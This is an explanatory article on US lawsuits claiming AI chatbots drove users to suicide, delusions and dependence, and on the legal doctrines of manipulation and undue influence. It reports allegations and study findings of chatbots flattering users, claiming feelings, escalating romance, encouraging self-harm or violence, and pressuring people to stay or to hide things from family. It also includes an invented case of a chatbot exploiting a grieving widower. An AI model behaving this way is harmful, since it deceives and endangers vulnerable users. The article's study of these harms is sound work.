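# Legal and social responses to claims that AI chatbots psychologically harm or coerce their users

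## What chatbots are accused of, and how the accusations reached the courts

Since 2023, families, users and state officials have accused the makers of AI chatbots of causing psychological harm. They allege that chatbots fed delusions, deepened isolation, encouraged suicide or manipulated people into dependence. Most of their lawsuits are in the United States. Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. The ones in dispute run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next words. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Others are companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant. The best-known companion chatbot app in the litigation is Character.AI, where users talk with fictional characters.

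Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Plaintiffs' lawyers write them and choose which parts of a chat history to quote. The claims in a complaint are allegations until a company concedes them or a court finds them true.

### Five kinds of allegation

The most serious accusation is that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese civil engineer, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group whose lawyers represent the family, alleges that ChatGPT, without prompting, led the boy into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. The group says he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family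 Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family also alleges that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The same outlet reports that OpenAI has responded to the San Francisco suits as a group by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules on defective products do not apply to it.

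Other plaintiffs describe a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce an increasingly unfounded belief. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes the case of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, who began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as help with his writing. His father alleges that Gemini's tone changed once Gavalas started using Gemini Live, the voice version. The chatbot allegedly spoke as though it could influence real events, called him its "husband", and by late September was giving him missions to "liberate" it. On one of these missions, he went with knives to a storage area near Miami's airport to intercept a truck, which never came. He died by suicide on 2 October. A Google spokesperson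 responded that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, and much of the dispute will be about whether such reminders were enough.

Lawyers bring delusion claims for people with and without a psychiatric history. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had. The Habib family makes a different causal claim, since they say the child was healthy to begin with.

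In cases of emotional dependence and isolation, the injury builds up through habitual use. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma in the court papers, sued Google in the first week of November 2026. Her lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that AI Mode, a Gemini-powered feature of Google Search, appeared one day on her school laptop without her looking for a chatbot. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, and she once asked it how to stop her "addiction" to asking it questions. The lawyers allege that Gemini convinced her she had several severe psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress from family and friends. Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the case, notes that Google announced the same week that it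 would switch off its AI tools for schools by default. A Google executive told the Times that schools still could not remove AI from search entirely, because the two are "deeply integrated".

Accusations that chatbots sexually or romantically exploited minors appear mainly in the suits against Character.AI. In December 2024 two Texas parents sued the company. One alleged that the app had exposed an 11-year-old girl "consistently to hypersexualized interactions", according to the complaint quoted in Fox Business' *AI chatbot encouraged teen to kill his parents, lawsuit claims*. She was nine when she first used it, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024). Character.AI barred users under 18 from its main open-ended chat feature in late November 2025, K-12 Dive reported.

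The Texas suit also concerned a 17-year-old who had complained to a chatbot about limits on his screen time. The chatbot allegedly replied with sympathy for children who murder their parents. Nobody died in that case, but later suits involve third parties who were killed or nearly killed. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. They allege, as WTOP reported, that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her before he killed her in 2025. James Gates, of North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him. OpenAI replied that it had banned the user and was cooperating with police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. Neither Adams nor Gates was the chatbot's user, so a company cannot readily blame the injured person for misusing the product.

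The kinds overlap. Gavalas's father alleges a delusion, a romance, a near-attack on strangers and a suicide, all within about two months.

### The design features that plaintiffs blame

Plaintiffs trace these varied injuries to a few features, beginning with training on user approval. After a model has learned from text, its developer shapes how it responds in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the central step, reinforcement learning. The company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them using a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Because people often like agreement, a model that learns from their approval can drift towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate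 the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such a model as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving the responses.

The accusations also target chatbots' humanlike personas. A chatbot may have a name, a voice and a stock of affectionate phrases, and people readily respond to these as they would to a person. Users come to Character.AI for the personas, but Gavalas's family alleges that Gemini took one on without his asking.

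Memory lets a chatbot carry details from one session into another, so a relationship or a delusion can resume where it stopped. OpenAI has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

Long conversations can also reinforce a false belief within a single session, because the model bases each reply on the text that precedes it. After hundreds of messages in which both sides have treated the belief as true, the model is more likely to keep doing so. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that safeguards, such as giving out a crisis number, can weaken as a conversation goes on.

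The last item, engagement goals, is a claim about motive. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state attorneys general treat sycophancy and the mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and build dependency. OpenAI's description of its testing gives this limited support, because it lists "usage patterns" among the measures the company checks when it tries a new model on a small group of users. But a company can track usage without training a model to prolong it, and internal documents would be better evidence on that point than anything yet public.

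### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An episode in April 2025 gave plaintiffs OpenAI's own account of how approval can distort a model. OpenAI had revised GPT-4o from time to time since adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a revision that was markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions in response. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the affair.

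OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's review did not stop the release. Automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead on the basis of the positive results despite the testers' concerns. It called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

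OpenAI's admission is good evidence that training on approval can produce sycophancy and that the company knew this by May 2025, because making it went against the company's interest. It is weaker evidence about any particular plaintiff. The faulty version was live for only a few days, and Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents brought the best-known suit, died on 11 April, before its release. Plaintiffs therefore blame GPT-4o as a whole. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, note that several complaints describe people who used ChatGPT safely until GPT-4o arrived. Both work for the Tech Justice Law Project, which filed those complaints. They add that OpenAI later moved to limit the model's sycophancy but reversed course when customers objected.

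### From a death in Belgium to suits by nine states

The first widely reported case involved Chai, a chatbot app from a smaller company. In March 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after exchanging messages for six weeks with "Eliza", one of the app's chatbots. He had been extremely anxious about climate change, and the chatbot reportedly encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. His widow shared the chat logs with journalists. Chai's founder acknowledged the incident and said the company was working on safety.

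American litigation began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. She later told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Parents in Texas, Colorado and New York then filed their own suits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle these cases.

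The litigation reached ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had coached their 16-year-old son Adam towards suicide. OpenAI says that if ChatGPT played any part in his death, it was because he misused it. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, all concerning people who had died by suicide or developed delusions after extensive use of GPT-4o. Batt and Dinçer give their ages as 17 to 48, and with these cases the litigation was no longer mainly about children.

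On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued over his son's death in what was apparently the first wrongful-death case against Gemini. Florida sued OpenAI in June. In July, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) reported a suit alleging that ChatGPT had stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life.

The largest group of complaints came on 13 and 14 October 2026, when OpenAI faced 13 new ones. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Four came from private individuals, including Habib and Gates, and the last was a proposed class action over children's data. Newspapers did not report the Gates case until November, and some date its filing to 5 November. Emma's parents sued Google that week.

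The number of suits is a poor measure of how common the harm is. A few legal teams have brought many of them. Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI before October, and the eight states share counsel and whole passages of text in their complaints, as Bernard and Hendrix point out. Complaints may resemble one another because of a common pattern of injury, common drafting, or both.

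### How a civil case proceeds, and who must prove what

A civil case can lead to payment of money or a court order, but not to prison. It begins with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims, or causes of action, based on them. Gates brings nine claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). The parties may then dispute which court should hear the case. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that Emma's parents sued in a California state court and that the case soon moved to federal court.

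When many suits raise the same questions, California can assign them to one judge in a coordinated proceeding. Focal News reported that Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 such suits against OpenAI by 1 December 2026. Each family keeps its own case and must prove its own injury, unlike in a class action, where a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a whole group.

The defendant's first major chance to end a case is a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. So when a federal judge let most of Garcia's suit go forward in May 2025, she did not decide whether Character.AI had harmed anyone.

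If the case survives, the defendant files an answer that admits or denies the allegations and raises defences. The two sides then exchange evidence in a stage called discovery, when they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In chatbot cases, discovery should produce complete chat logs, safety tests and internal messages, though companies may resist handing them over. In a separate New Mexico suit over the design of Meta's platforms, a judge had to order the company to produce records about its AI chatbots. After discovery, either side may ask for judgment without a trial by arguing that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Otherwise, a jury or judge decides the case at trial. The parties can settle at any point, which usually leaves the disputed facts undecided.

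The plaintiff bears most of the burden of proof and must show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. In an injury case, those elements include a breach of a legal duty or a defect in the product, actual harm, and a causal link between them. To establish that link, the plaintiff must prove both general causation, meaning that a chatbot can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it did so in this person. The defendant must prove its own affirmative defences, which may include misuse by the user. In California, punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, require stronger proof, namely "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. An attorney general who sues over false claims of safety must instead show that the company misled consumers, and under many consumer-protection laws can win without proving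 that a chatbot injured any of them.

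## How to tell coercive persuasion from ordinary influence

Plaintiffs often accuse chatbots of "manipulation", but proving manipulation does not by itself win a lawsuit. Tech Justice Law says that two of its clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, became psychotic after months of "sustained psychological manipulation" by ChatGPT. It alleges that the chatbot exploited Hill's longing to communicate with a dead loved one and Works's wish for a reliable source of information. The legal claims the group lists for its October 2026 suits include product liability, negligence and invasion of privacy, but not manipulation. OpenAI disputes the San Francisco suits as a group. To succeed, a plaintiff has to base the case on a wrong that courts recognise, and which wrong fits depends on the kind of influence the chatbot had.

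### From reasons to threats

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons that they can weigh for themselves. A chatbot that sets out the benefits and risks of moving abroad does this, and a user who moves and regrets it has no complaint about the method. An accuser must therefore show that the chatbot did something other than offer reasons. Coercion, at the opposite extreme, uses a threat so serious that no reasonable person would resist it. The nearest equivalents in California contract law are duress, which involves unlawful confinement, and menace, which involves a threat of confinement or injury. A chatbot cannot physically confine anyone, so the disputes are mostly about influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion.

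Deception is the clearest form of influence between ordinary persuasion and coercion. A deceiver causes a false belief by making a false statement or hiding something. To win a fraud claim in California, a plaintiff must show a misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false, an intent to make the victim rely on it, justified reliance, and resulting damage. If a companion chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, the chat log may quickly prove the false statement. It is much harder to prove that the company knew of the statement and wanted users to believe it.

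Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three groups. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden. The second treats it as trickery that produces a faulty belief or emotion, and the third as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each theory misses cases that most people would count as manipulation. Guilt trips and nagging are rarely hidden, for example, and peer pressure need not involve a trick. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, uses a working distinction close to the first view, in which persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often conceals the influencer's aims or exploits emotional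 and cognitive weaknesses.

Someone who accuses a chatbot of manipulation should name the particular tactic and explain what was wrong with it, but does not need to settle the philosophical question of what manipulation is. Pointing to an emotional tone is not enough, since graphic warnings about smoking appeal to fear and few people would call them manipulative. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed is a better example of manipulation, because the guilt is unwarranted and serves to prolong the conversation.

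Undue influence is a legal ground for undoing a transaction obtained by unfair pressure on a vulnerable person. The accuser must show both the vulnerability and the excessive pressure, but does not have to show that anyone lied. Coercive persuasion is a broader and more contested idea. It refers to sustained influence, by means such as isolation, dependence and deception, that is said to overcome a person's capacity to choose. The accuser must prove that the victim lost that capacity, not merely that the victim chose badly or for poor reasons.

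### Whether manipulation requires intent

Some definitions of manipulation require intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) quotes one by the scholars Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who describe manipulation as intentional, covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. People disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, so under this definition an accuser would do better to look for intent inside the company, perhaps in a document showing that staff set out to exploit lonely users.

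The philosopher Marcia Baron requires less. She thinks a manipulator must want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it, but need not be aware of manipulating anyone. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who makes the relatives who neglect her feel guilty by sending them extravagant gifts. Manne thinks the gifts are manipulative even though Joan has no conscious wish to cause guilt.

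Michael Klenk's account fits software more easily. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains his "indifference criterion", under which an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons. A system that shows people whatever holds their attention would meet this criterion even if nobody intended harm. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already proposed a definition of manipulation for language models that does not require intent. It covers systematic behaviour that a model's training objective encourages, but not behaviour that occurs by error. In a trial, this definition would distinguish a pattern that training had rewarded from a single bizarre reply.

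Whether the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was manipulative depends on the definition used. OpenAI described the update's sycophancy as the unintended result of several changes. If so, it was not manipulation in Susser's sense. Under Baron's definition, plaintiffs could argue that the company wanted users' approval and was reckless to release the update after expert testers had raised concerns. Under Klenk's, the answer depends on how far users' approval shaped the replies at the expense of accuracy, which OpenAI says it also rewarded. But Klenk's test is easy to meet, since even an advertising jingle is meant to work without revealing reasons, so proving only indifference does little to justify damages.

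A civil court can avoid deciding whether a chatbot has a mind by examining the company's conduct instead. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system's intention could be found in its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or the effects that someone could have foreseen. The paper acknowledges that an AI has no "guilty mind" and would generally fail the test of intent in criminal law. Among civil claims, fraud requires knowledge and intent, but a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress can succeed on reckless disregard of the likely harm if the conduct was outrageous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another option, calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. This test is close to ordinary negligence, and judges would probably find it the easiest to apply.

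### What courts made of "brainwashing"

American courts have already heard claims that people lost their ability to choose freely even though no one used force on them. The theory behind those claims originated in the Korean War, when Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA operative, used the word "brainwashing" to explain why some American prisoners seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. In 1961 Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein published the main scholarly books on the subject. Schein called the process coercive persuasion and thought it could occur wherever physical, social or psychological forces kept a person from leaving. The psychologist Margaret Singer later applied the theory to new religious movements, whose members were usually not physically confined.

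Singer chaired a task force on "deceptive and indirect" persuasion for the American Psychological Association. One of the association's boards rejected the task force's report on 11 May 1987. The association's *APA BSERP Memorandum* (1987) says the report lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. Jeffrey Fisher, one of two outside reviewers, wrote that the field had no good, hard data and that the task force had relied on anecdotes and on press stories that were probably atypical. The other, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, thought the term "brainwashing" explained nothing. The board said it had too little information to take a position on the issue, so it did not declare the theory false. Fisher's criticism applies equally to much of what the public knows about chatbots, since lawyers and reporters also select striking cases.

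The association had by then taken part in a lawsuit against the Unification Church, the movement led by Sun Myung Moon. In early 1987 it signed the *Molko brief*, which dismissed the plaintiffs' claim of coercive persuasion as a "negative value judgement in scientific garb". The association withdrew its name soon afterwards for procedural reasons.

In January 1979, two strangers at a San Francisco bus stop invited David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, to dinner. He asked if they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night they took him to a rural camp, where lectures, exercise and group discussions filled the days and someone accompanied him everywhere. On the twelfth day he learned that his hosts belonged to the Unification Church. He stayed, gave it $6,000 and became a member. Recruiters misled Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, in much the same way and told her the truth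 after 22 days. Both left after "deprogrammers" hired by their parents abducted them and talked them out of their beliefs. Molko and Leal then sued the Church.

In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Church conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that its members had lied. It argued that the lies no longer mattered because Molko and Leal knew the truth before they formally joined. The two replied that coercive persuasion had by then left them unable to act on it. The Supreme Court of California held that a jury could decide who was right. The justices did not decide whether brainwashing exists. They reasoned that because experts disagreed about it, it was a question of fact, and the lower courts should not have ended the case without a trial. The court revived the claims for fraud and emotional distress, along with Molko's claim that the Church had obtained his $6,000 by undue influence.

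The Church also relied on religious freedom, but the court answered that the Constitution protects belief absolutely while allowing the state to regulate conduct, including lying to recruits. The vote was 6 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. Anderson dissented, objecting that the majority was imposing liability for religious persuasion itself (*Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, the same case under the other plaintiff's name).

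Two years later, a federal court was less receptive to claims of coercive persuasion. Steven Fishman, charged with eleven counts of mail fraud, wanted to argue that the Church of Scientology's influence had contributed to his insanity. He offered Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe as experts. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the *Frye* test, under which a scientific theory was admissible only if the relevant field generally accepted it. The judge contrasted a harmless beggar with a mugger holding a knife, who everyone agrees can overcome a victim's will. Experts did not agree that anyone could do so without force, or on how to measure the effect. The judge excluded both experts' testimony on thought reform, but allowed Singer to describe her examination of Fishman and give an opinion on his state of mind.

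The judge treated the rejection of Singer's report as significant, though he dated the rejection to October 1988, more than a year after the memo. The International Cultic Studies Association says other judges have since relied on his opinion. Federal courts and most state courts now use the *Daubert* test instead, under which general acceptance is one of several considerations.

*Molko* and *Fishman* are compatible because the courts answered different questions. The California justices decided that the plaintiffs' own accounts raised a factual dispute even without the experts, while the federal judge decided what an expert could tell a jury. Only *Molko* binds the San Francisco court handling the coordinated suits against OpenAI. But a plaintiff whose case depends on an expert saying that a chatbot overcame someone's free will still risks having that testimony excluded, as similar testimony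 was in *Fishman*. Testimony about the user's symptoms and state of mind should be safer.

### Why lies were easier to prove

A court can establish deception without measuring anyone's free will. Witnesses or records can show what someone said, and other evidence can show that it was false. In the religious cases, a judge could also ask whether a recruiter had hidden the Church's name without asking whether a convert's faith was genuine. In *Molko*, however, both plaintiffs had learned the truth before joining, so a jury would still have to decide whether coercive persuasion had kept them from acting on it.

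Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have a harder time showing that the user was deceived at the outset, because most users know they are talking to a program. Google says Gemini made this clear to Jonathan Gavalas. Plaintiffs can look for other false statements, such as a chatbot's claim to be conscious or to hold a professional licence. They can also challenge the company's assurances about safety, as eight states are doing.

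*Molko* helps these plaintiffs in one respect, because it allows a jury to find that a disclosure came too late to be effective. A reminder that "I am an AI" would not automatically defeat a claim if the user had already lost the ability to take it in. But the court distinguished people deceived into an intense process of influence from those who enter one knowingly, as a novice enters a monastery. Someone who downloads a companion chatbot in search of a romance is more like the novice, while someone who opens a writing assistant and finds it calling him its husband, as Gavalas's father alleges, is arguably closer to Molko.

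### Testing a chatbot for undue influence

Undue influence does not require a lie. In the leading California case, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. He said he had gone 40 hours without sleep when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment. They told him to resign immediately, said there was no time to see a lawyer, and warned that if he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He signed, and tried to get his job back after the charges were dismissed.

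In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal ruled that these facts, if true, would allow him to cancel the resignation. The court described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The person must be unusually susceptible, whether from age, illness, exhaustion or distress, and the other side must apply excessive pressure. Ordinary salesmanship is not undue influence, so a shopper cannot return a dress merely because the saleswoman used every sales tactic she had, and a buyer of desert land cannot cancel because the promised city was never built. To identify excessive pressure, the court listed seven warning signs and said that several usually appear together.

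The following invented case combines features of several complaints to show how the list applies. Martin, a 74-year-old widower, starts using a chatbot for recipes. He begins to talk about his late wife, and the chatbot starts writing as though it could pass on her words. They talk most nights for four months. It tells him his daughter would not understand and he should keep the conversations private. At two o'clock one morning, he says he may stop. The chatbot replies that his wife's voice will fade if he leaves, and that a paid plan would help it remember her. He buys a year's subscription for $240. Over the following weeks, he stops seeing his daughter and his doctor.

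| Warning sign in *Odorizzi* | Martin's case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | The sale happens at 2 a.m., but Martin chose the hour | Partly met |
| Unusual place | He is at home, where people normally use their phones | Fails; made for human persuaders |
| Demand to finish at once | The chatbot sets no deadline for paying | Fails |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | It says his wife's voice will fade | Met |
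| Several persuaders against one person | There is only one chatbot, though it never tires | Fails; made for human persuaders |
| No outside adviser | He is alone, and it has discouraged him from confiding in his daughter | Met |
| Claim that there is no time to consult an adviser | It never says this | Fails |

Two of the seven signs are clearly present and a third is partly present, so Martin's claim is arguable but not strong. His grief and isolation help him because the court said that great weakness in one party can make up for moderate pressure from the other. The list fits his case poorly because the judges had short confrontations in mind. In one of their examples, a broker and four companions woke a landowner at one in the morning to get her signature. A chatbot can work on a user for months, remember everything the user confides and imitate someone the user loved. The list includes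 none of this, but the court presented the seven signs as a common pattern, so a judge could reasonably add to them.

California's newer statutory definition, in force since January 2014, fits chatbots better in some ways. Under it, undue influence is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code § 15610.70*). A court must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. According to Quinn and Heisler's training presentation *Undue Influence* (2019), not all four elements need to be present.

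Martin clearly counts as vulnerable under the statute, which mentions distress, isolation and dependency. It also matters whether the influencer knew or should have known of the vulnerability. Martin described his grief to the chatbot at length, but his lawyers would have to persuade a court to treat what the software processed as something the company knew. The statute's examples of authority are all human roles, such as relatives, care providers and spiritual advisers, but the list is open-ended, and a chatbot that claims to carry messages from the dead comes close to being a spiritual adviser.

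The evidence about tactics is mixed. The chatbot used affection, which the statute names. It discouraged Martin from contacting his daughter but could not control whether he did, and he lost sleep without anyone keeping him awake. The $240 may be the price every customer pays, so it is weak evidence of unfairness. His break with his daughter is better evidence, because the statute counts a departure from a person's earlier conduct.

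Even if Martin won completely, he would gain little. Under *Odorizzi*, he could cancel the purchase. The Dolan Law Firm explains that financial elder abuse by undue influence requires someone to take or keep the property of an elder or dependent adult. That claim would therefore cover his subscription, but not his lost relationships or health. Undue influence doctrine could matter more if a chatbot persuaded a user to make a large gift or change a will, but in most of the suits over deaths and delusions, the central injury is not a transaction that a court can undo.

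Work on undue influence nevertheless still uses some of the older psychology. California's adult protection workers have a screening tool based on the same four elements. The California Elder Justice Coalition's *Undue Influence* lists both the tool and an interview with Singer, whom it calls an expert on the subject.

### Whether the user could simply leave

A company accused of coercion can reply that the user was free to close the app. Nobody stood over Martin, and he could have phoned his daughter at any time. On this view, the chatbot is like the judge's beggar, whom some people indulge and others ignore. It is also risky to assume that anyone who makes an odd choice has lost the power to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the writer Sarah Skwire, who accuses two economists of seeing manipulation when people poorer than they are simply make choices the economists dislike.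 Some people may prefer a chatbot's company to their family's, and a court should be slow to call that an injury.

Plaintiffs reply that dependence can weaken the freedom to leave without removing it. Molko, too, was formally free to leave. When he asked to go home, his hosts told him that a bus would leave at three in the morning, then urged him to stay. The Supreme Court of California still thought a jury should hear his fraud claim. It did reject Leal's claim of false imprisonment, and she admitted that nobody had restrained or threatened her. But it rejected the claim because she had stayed out of fear that her family would be damned, and the Constitution protects religious warnings of that kind. It did not hold that formal freedom to leave always defeats a claim.

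Some evidence suggests that chatbots make leaving harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identifies six tactics that companion apps use when people say goodbye, including appeals to emotional dependency and to the fear of missing out. It concludes that users stayed longer than they intended because of psychological pressure, not enjoyment. Its findings suggest that harsher tactics provoke a backlash, while subtler ones may prolong a conversation without the user noticing. This supports a charge of manipulation and may be relevant to the EU's ban on certain manipulative AI techniques. But prolonging a conversation is a much smaller effect than making someone abandon their family or want to die.

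*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) predicts that companions will be more persuasive than other chatbots, because users grow attached to them and tell them intimate things. This is an inference from experiments on language models in general, not from measurements of dependent users.

In an individual case, failed attempts to stop would be better evidence of dependence than hours of use, since people also spend long hours on things they enjoy. Emma's alleged question to Gemini about stopping her "addiction" would be evidence of that kind. She was also using a school laptop, which a child cannot easily give up because she needs it for class.

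## What chat logs, case reports and usage figures can show

The excerpts that lawyers select from chat histories cannot show what is typical. Researchers have looked for broader evidence in chat logs, accounts by users and relatives, medical records, and companies' counts of troubling conversations. All of this evidence is observational, meaning researchers record what happened without controlling who uses a chatbot.

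Each kind of evidence is incomplete. A chat log shows exactly what the chatbot wrote, but usually not what happened to the user afterward. A family member can describe how a user lost his job without having read any of his conversations. A psychiatrist can make a diagnosis and look for other illnesses, but often has only the patient's account of what the chatbot said. A company can search millions of conversations, but knows very little about the users.

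Observational evidence can prove that something happens. One authentic log in which a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thinking is enough to show that chatbots can do this. Such evidence is poor at showing how often harm occurs, because people usually enter observational studies after something has gone wrong. It is even worse at showing cause, because it rarely includes similar people who did not use a chatbot.

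### Chat logs from 19 users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through an online survey, advertised as a study of whether chatbots could "unintentionally cause harm". Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has hurt them emotionally. Journalists referred some after investigating their stories and confirming the real-world events in their logs. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, which was sensible for studying how delusional conversations work but means the study cannot be used to estimate what share of heavy users develop a delusion.

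The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, or labels for what a message does, which they later reduced to 28. Some codes apply to users' messages, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot's, such as claiming to have feelings. To label all 391,562 messages, the team used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and showed it each message together with the three before it. They then labelled 560 messages themselves as a check. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It scored 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters scored 0.613 among themselves on a similar measure, so they also disagreed fairly often. For one code, chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, the model's agreement with people was only 0.08, so counts of that behaviour mean very little.

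The chatbots often flattered their users. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with some mark of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures sound worse than they are, because they include messages that restate what the user has said to show understanding, as good listeners also do. Such restatements appear in 36.3% of chatbot messages. More worryingly, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

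The chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of their messages, and did so in 18 of the 19 logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages from either side as after other messages. Plaintiffs who say that companies use affection to hold people's attention may cite this finding. But the causation could run the other way, since users who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

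Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts or self-harm but only 82 of 133 for violence towards others, so an automated count can contain many false alarms. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, or about seven, and one or two users could account for most of these. It responded worse to violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in either 33.3% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, then take revenge if he still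 wanted to.

One of the 19 users died by suicide. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, so the rates describe that model better than its successors, although the team also found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats. Logs like these can also be used to test newer models, and a single log can be important evidence in its owner's lawsuit. But the study has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it cannot show which of the chatbots' behaviors, if any, harmed these users.

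### Accounts from 185 users and relatives

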